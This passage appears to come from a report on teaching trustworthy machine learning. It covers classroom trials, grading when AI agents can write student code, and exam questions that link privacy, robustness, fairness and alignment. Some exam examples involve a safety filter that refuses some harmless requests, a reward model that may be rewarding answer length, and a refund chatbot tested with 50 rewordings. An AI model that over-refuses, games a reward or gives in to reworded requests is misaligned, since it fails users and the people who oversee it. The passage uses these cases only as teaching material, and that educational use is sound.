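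Few of these courses are large enough for a trial, so several universities would have to cooperate. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) shows that such a trial is possible. Learning should be measured with a test, because questionnaire answers can be ambiguous. In the 2026 trial, students who thought the AI aids had improved their course rated the statement "I learned a lot in this course" 4.18 on average, compared with 3.35 among those who thought the aids had made it worse. The second group may have learned less, or may just have been annoyed.

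A class of about 34 can run a smaller experiment in which students serve as their own controls. Half of them study how private training affects small groups, and the other half study how adversarial training exposes training data. Everyone then answers questions on both connections, and the teacher compares each student's score on the one they studied with their score on the other. Each half then learns the connection it missed. This experiment could detect an average gap between the two scores of half the standard deviation of the students' individual gaps. It tests only whether teaching a connection helps, not whether a combined course is worth having.

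### Grading when AI agents can write the code

AI agents can now do much of the coding in a typical lab, so a working program is weak evidence that a student understands it. Courses differ widely in how much of the grade comes from work a teacher can watch students do.

| Course | Graded work | What a teacher can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, fall 2025 | Four assignments 60%, two exams 30%, attendance 10% | Both exams |
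| ETH Zurich, autumn 2025 | Written exam and a group project | The exam |
| Harvard, fall 2025 | Replication with an extension, then a research paper and poster | Poster session and meetings with staff |
| UMass Amherst, fall 2025 | Assignments 40%, project 50%, attendance 10% | Presentations |
| Shibaura, 2024 | Team presentation 30%, final team presentation and report 50%, attendance 20% | Presentations |

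Cornell discourages the use of AI on assignments, requires students who use it to hand in their prompts, and checks at random whether they understand their code. It bans AI in the exams, but these carry too little weight to ensure on their own that students who pass have learned the material. A student whose agent earns full marks on every assignment, and who attends every class, would have 70 points before the exams and 82 after scoring 40 percent on both. A simple remedy is to require students to pass the exams as well as the course.

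ETH Zurich publishes past exams, so students can practise and teachers elsewhere can reuse the questions. UMass Amherst lists no exam, but its groups present their work every week, so a teacher can at least question them. Shibaura grades only attendance and team work, so a student who contributes little to the team can pass.

Doctoral students at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria took three quizzes and a longer final one. Their instructor likes quizzes because they track students' progress without long homework. Quizzes are also hard for an AI agent to take on a student's behalf, at least in a supervised room. CISPA (2026), a German research centre for information security, combines scores for assignments, exams, questions and presentations in its own trustworthy machine learning course.

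Harvard asked students to reproduce the main result of a published paper and add a small extension, such as testing the result on another model. The staff chose this because a published figure is hard to reproduce but easy to check. They required the extension so that students couldn't just run a coding agent on the paper's code, though they expected AI tools to eventually make the extension too easy as well. The method also relied on students being mostly at graduate level and caring more about the subject than the grade, so it would be risky in a large undergraduate class.

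The part of Harvard's method most worth copying is the required meeting with a member of staff. A teacher could give each student ten minutes and ask for a prediction about their own project. For example, a student who trained a private model could predict what would happen to the smallest group if the clipping limit were halved, then run the experiment to check. The student has to answer in person, even if an AI agent wrote the code. For 30 students this takes five hours, about as long as marking their reports at ten minutes each.

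Oral exams can also assess skills that projects are supposed to teach, such as communication and reasoning about the people a system affects. Zare and colleagues found that their six courses often practised both but rarely assessed either explicitly. The student could explain the result to someone in the smallest group, and the teacher could mark whether the explanation is correct and whether that person would understand it.

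### Exam questions that cross from one property to another

Students in a combined course should learn to use an idea from one unit in another. An exam can test this with a case that the lectures did not cover.

A question can test whether students can apply a privacy guarantee to robustness. A bank trains a model with differential privacy at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and the model has a 10 percent chance of approving a certain applicant. An attacker adds four false records to the training data. How high can that chance go? Each record can multiply it by at most e^0.5, so four can multiply it by at most e², or about 7.4, and the limit is 74 percent. With five records, the same calculation gives 122 percent, which is useless as a limit. A strong student will instead apply the guarantee to the chance of rejection, which was 90 percent. Five records can divide it by at most e^2.5, or about 12.2, so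 it can fall no lower than about 7.4 percent, and the chance of approval stays below 93 percent.

The fairness identity also applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot's safety filter is meant to refuse dangerous requests, which make up 10 percent of requests in one country and 1 percent in another. In both countries, 80 percent of refused requests are dangerous, and the filter misses 20 percent of dangerous requests. The identity then implies that the filter refuses 2.2 percent of harmless requests in the first country and 0.2 percent in the second. Students should then say whether better training would close this gap. The gap would shrink if the filter refused fewer harmless requests, but if precision and miss rates stayed equal across the two countries, it would disappear only if the filter refused no harmless requests or caught no dangerous ones.

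For interpretability and alignment, the exam could adapt the random-network test for probes. A question could describe a reward model that agrees with people's choices on 85 percent of new pairs of answers, and ask what a developer should check before claiming that it has learned what people value. The student should ask for a simple baseline. If always choosing the longer answer scores 78 percent, length could explain most of the reward model's success, and testing the model on pairs of equal length would help show whether it does.

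At least one question should use an idea that doesn't transfer, or students will learn to answer yes every time. For example, suppose a shop's chatbot has passed a test in which none of 50 rewordings got it to approve a refund above $100. The shop then adds a second program that rewrites the chatbot's answers in a friendlier tone. Does the test result still hold, as a privacy guarantee would? It doesn't, because the second program can easily turn "we will look into it" into a promise of a refund.

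The Colorado markers agreed far more often about whether an essay discussed fairness at all (79 to 88 percent) than about how deeply. Teachers should therefore mark written answers against a list of yes-or-no points. For the bank question, the list might include whether the student multiplied the factor once for each record, noticed that 122 percent is impossible, and explained why a larger ε gives the attacker more influence.
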